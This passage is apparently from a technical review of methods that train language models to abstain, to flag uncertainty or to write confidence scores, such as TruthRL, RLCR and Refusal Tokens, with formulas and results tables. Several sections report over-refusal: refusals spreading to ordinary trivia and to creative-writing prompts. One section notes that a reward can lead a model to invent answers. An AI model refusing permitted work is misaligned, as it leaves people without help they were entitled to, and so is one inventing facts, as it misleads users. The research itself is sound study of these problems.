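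At a fixed coverage, a method can lower risk by correcting answers that used to be wrong or by choosing more accurately which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects exactly:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*dis

Here *c* is the coverage and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*ans measures answering ability as the number of original errors the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. *G*dis measures distinguishing ability as the share of declined questions that the original model would have gotten wrong.

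Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A new method answers 70 of them, and 84% of the 30 it declines are original errors. If it leaves the other answers unchanged, its risk is

0.40/0.70 − 0 − (0.30/0.70) × 0.84 ≈ 0.21.

If training also improves the answers enough to make *G*ans 0.05, the risk falls to 0.16. Declining 30 questions at random would give a *G*dis of only 0.40.

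Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025). The standard version of TruthRL scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. Training compares responses to the same question, so if abstentions also scored −1, the model would have no reason to prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. When Wei and colleagues used that scoring, abstentions almost disappeared.

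The comparison covers Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions. The averages below are over all nine combinations of model and question set. The figure for random abstention is derived from the published risks.

| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, random abstention | about 55% | 0% |
| Original model, answer probability | 59.47% | 0% |
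| Original model, P(True) | 74.84% | 0% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL seems far better at detecting its errors when compared with answer probability, but that advantage disappears when it is compared with semantic entropy. TruthRL still has a lower average risk (26.9%, compared with 31.3%), but only because its answers are better.

TruthRL's disclaimers are still informative. They match a method that draws ten extra answers to every question at identifying the original model's errors, and they need only one response. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to put much of the available signal into words, at least on questions like those in training. The measure may slightly overstate TruthRL's performance, because it counts an abstention as justified whenever the original model answered wrongly, even if training has since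 taught the model the right answer.

Better answers also contribute substantially to Wei and colleagues' results. On questions that ask the model to compare two named things, correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and use an estimator to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS. Reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the estimator then withholds the least confident answers. The table compares average risks at each abstention-trained model's coverage. UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

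| Abstention-trained model | Its own risk | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with semantic entropy, so a developer would have done better to skip the abstention training. TruthRL was much harder to beat. Across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points, while on the other two models TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average.

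In Llama, the accuracy training also often made semantic entropy and the other untrained estimators much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe that the researchers refitted to the trained model declined less, which is a reason for developers who use TAPS to refit the probe after each round of training.

TAPS is much easier to adjust than TruthRL. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a range of abstention rewards. When abstaining scored −1, the same as an error, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, it answered far fewer questions, although by the threshold formula it should still answer whenever its chance of being right is above 5%. Raising the reward further made little difference. An estimator added to TruthRL can only withhold more answers, because TruthRL produces no answer to the questions it declines.

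These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and short questions that the models answered from memory. The researchers trained a separate model on each dataset's questions, so the results don't show whether TAPS or TruthRL works better on a new subject.

Wei and colleagues did test TruthRL on new subjects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested it on other question sets without giving it documents. The trained model answered 75% of the questions in Natural Questions but only 24% of those in MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions take several steps. The original model had been right on 44% of Natural Questions and 11% of MuSiQue, so the trained model declined more often on the set that was harder for the original. It still answered too often on MuSiQue, where two thirds of its answers were wrong, because TruthRL's reward favors answering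 only when the chance of being right is above half.

On grade-school mathematics, the model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91% of the problems, while the one trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and answered 85% correctly. Wei and colleagues count this as evidence that TruthRL generalizes. The result shows that TruthRL did not make the model refuse mathematics in general, but it is weak evidence that the model recognizes its own mathematical errors. The model answered 12.7% of the problems wrongly, so it abstained on less than a fifth of the problems it failed to solve.

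### Special tokens for uncertainty

Training can also give doubt its own symbol. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" token to several models' vocabularies and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Normally, the training target puts all the probability on the true next token. When the model's top prediction was wrong, they moved a share *λ* of the target to the new token:

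*λ* = ½ × (1 − *p*true/*p*max).

Here *p*true is the model's probability for the true token and *p*max is its highest probability for any token. If the text is "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gives "Germany" 40% and "France" 10%, then *λ* is 0.375 and the new target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% "I don't know". When the model's top prediction is right, *λ* is 0, and an extra penalty discourages the "I don't know" token.

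The method needs no labeled questions, so tests on factual questions already measure some transfer. The researchers turned the questions into incomplete sentences and gave them to Mistral 7B after training on a billion tokens of text:

| PopQA, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Original model with semantic entropy | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |
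| Model with the new token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

With the token, the model gave as many right answers as with semantic entropy and fewer wrong ones, but it lost more than two fifths of the original model's right answers. On TriviaQA, it lost none of them, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 52% to 72.5%. The token worked poorly in the two smallest models tested (70 and 160 million parameters), where the number of right answers fell sharply.

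*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on responses that each begin with a token marking the response as a refusal or an answer. When a user asks a question, the developer inserts the refusal token if its probability is above a chosen threshold, and the model then usually refuses. The developer can therefore adjust how often the model abstains by changing the threshold, without retraining.

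On CoCoNot, which includes unanswerable questions, unsafe requests, and tasks the model cannot perform, adding a refusal token reduced wrongful refusals from 18% to 13% and raised the F1 score for refusing from 0.918 to 0.940, without any threshold adjustment. With a separate token for each kind of refusal, developers can make the model more cautious about one kind while leaving the others nearly unchanged.

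However, the labels depend on the type of question rather than on what the model knows, so refusals can spread to other types of question. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 refusals of questions that were unclear about time or concerned events after its cutoff. Refusals of ordinary trivia questions in TriviaQA then rose from about 0% to 15%, and refusals of other kinds of CoCoNot question rose from about 40% to 50%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions with dates, so that a date alone no longer predicted a refusal, prevented this spread.

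### Rewarding an accurate confidence score

A model can also learn to write a probability with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model writes, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out to

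*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's average reward is therefore highest when it writes *q* = *p*. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for writing 70%, 0.45 for writing 50% and 0.40 for writing 100%. The average reward at *q* = *p* is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not encourage this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

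Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They then tested it on that set and on six others, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy, both alone and with separate estimators:

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, new sets | Calibration error, new sets |
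|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model's written confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary model's answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the ordinary model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR's written confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was nearly as accurate as ordinary training on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On the new datasets, the classifier's AUROC fell, while RLCR's hardly changed. Of these methods, RLCR provides the best evidence that training uncertainty into a model can help that uncertainty carry over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one model for both the answer and the confidence score helps, because the score can use the same internal representations as the answer.

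RLCR's advantage over the classifier depends on the training data. When that data was mathematics instead, the classifier scored higher than RLCR on mathematics (0.78, compared with 0.67), and RLCR led only narrowly on new datasets (0.60, compared with 0.55). A calibration error of 0.21 means that the written confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

The reward accounts for most of RLCR's improvement in calibration. RLCR models also write out an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number, but asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on new sets only to 0.39. RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.26.

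### Changing the credit for abstaining

TruthRL gives every abstention the same score, whether the question is easy or hard for the model. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the training signal to the difficulty. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, of which one is right, five are wrong and two abstain. The share of attempted answers that are right, *p̂*, is 1/6. After the usual group normalization, each abstention has an advantage of about 0.71, and a positive advantage makes a response more likely. TIAR adds 1 − 2*p̂*, or 0.67, which nearly doubles the advantage. If five answers were right and one wrong, the advantage would be the same size but negative, making abstention less likely.

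TIAR and TruthRL were compared by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and testing them on AbstentionBench. All the training questions have answers, so this tests whether learning to abstain when the model doesn't know the answer transfers to unanswerable questions. With Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. In 31 fair coin flips, at least 17 would land heads about 36% of the time. On the six datasets with full results, the differences ranged from −1.3 to +2.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. TIAR's idea is sensible, but these results don't establish that it improves on TruthRL.

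*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for identifying what is missing from a question. One training problem asks for *x*² + *y* but defines only *x*. The model gets 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if its explanation matches a reference explanation, in this case that *y* is undefined. On answerable questions, it gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

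After supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4%. It correctly explained the problem on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Wrongful abstentions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. On two benchmarks it had not trained on, correct abstentions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%.

The original model already had much of this ability. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, though it wrongly abstained more often than the trained model.

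The reward also discourages admitting ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, the reward deducts a point for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong guess. Liang and colleagues target questions that nobody could answer as posed, and the penalty does limit over-refusal, since wrongful abstentions rose to 36.2% without it. But a model that follows this reward perfectly would explain why *y* is undefined and still invent the title of an obscure dissertation rather than admit it didn't know it.

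### Training only on facts the model knows

R-Tuning's starting point was that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Longer training responses can have the same effect, since they often mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, remove the unknown facts with a method called Recall Rewrite:

1. A stronger model splits each training response into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
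2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on about 3,500 examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. When the examples were ordinary, Wikipedia supported 36% of the model's claims. When they were rewritten, it supported 56%, but the model refused 252 of the requests instead of 4. Rewriting the examples cut supported claims by about half and unsupported claims by more than three quarters. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher share of supported claims to a more conservative model rather than to better answers at equal coverage.

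Another experiment shows how refusals become linked to knowledge. The researchers trained three versions of the model with the same prompts and the same number of refusals (302), and varied only the share of known facts in the other responses.

| Factual claims in training that the model knew | Biographies refused, of 500 | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
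| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The 302 refusals had almost no effect when the other examples taught the model to state facts it didn't know. This might help explain R-Tuning's poor results at matched coverage, because its original examples also contain correct answers that the model had missed. The experiment used one small model, and the responses differed in how many claims they contained.

On unanswerable questions, the rewritten examples mostly made the model more cautious. On one test built around invented concepts, correct refusals rose from 51% to 79%, but wrongful refusals also rose, from about 24% to 47%. When refusals were treated as a yes-or-no detector of unanswerable questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.66. The caution also spread to tasks that need little factual knowledge. The model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for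 creative writing.

### Inside the model or outside it?

The main argument for keeping abstention outside the model is control. A medical service and a trivia game can use the same model with different thresholds, and a developer can replace a weak estimator without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that abstention training justifies giving up that control only if it does better than an accurate model with a good estimator.

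However, an outside estimator adds work, and it is most useful when the response is a single answer that a program can accept or withhold. A long reply about a medicine might contain nine correct statements and one invented dose, and withholding the whole reply would also remove the correct statements.

A model that abstains by itself needs no second system and can fit its response to what it doesn't know. It can answer part of a question, say which detail is missing, or warn about the dose and leave the other nine statements alone. This matters most in free conversation, where nobody has defined in advance what counts as an answer. But training on complete refusals doesn't guarantee this behavior, and most tests of these methods use short questions with one answer. Becker and colleagues used biographies instead, and there the model changed mainly by refusing whole requests.

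Developers can train a model to express uncertainty and still decide separately when it should answer. RLCR trains a model to write a confidence score, and developers can choose how their application uses it. Refusal tokens also let developers set the threshold. Whether such a score is better than a separate estimator probably depends on how far the questions are from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit from internal abstention when training and test questions came from the same datasets, but Damani and colleagues found a clear benefit on new ones. Damani and colleagues' main comparison did not include semantic entropy, the untrained estimator that matched TruthRL's abstentions. Comparing RLCR with semantic entropy on unfamiliar subjects, with both answering the same share of questions, would address the disagreement directly.
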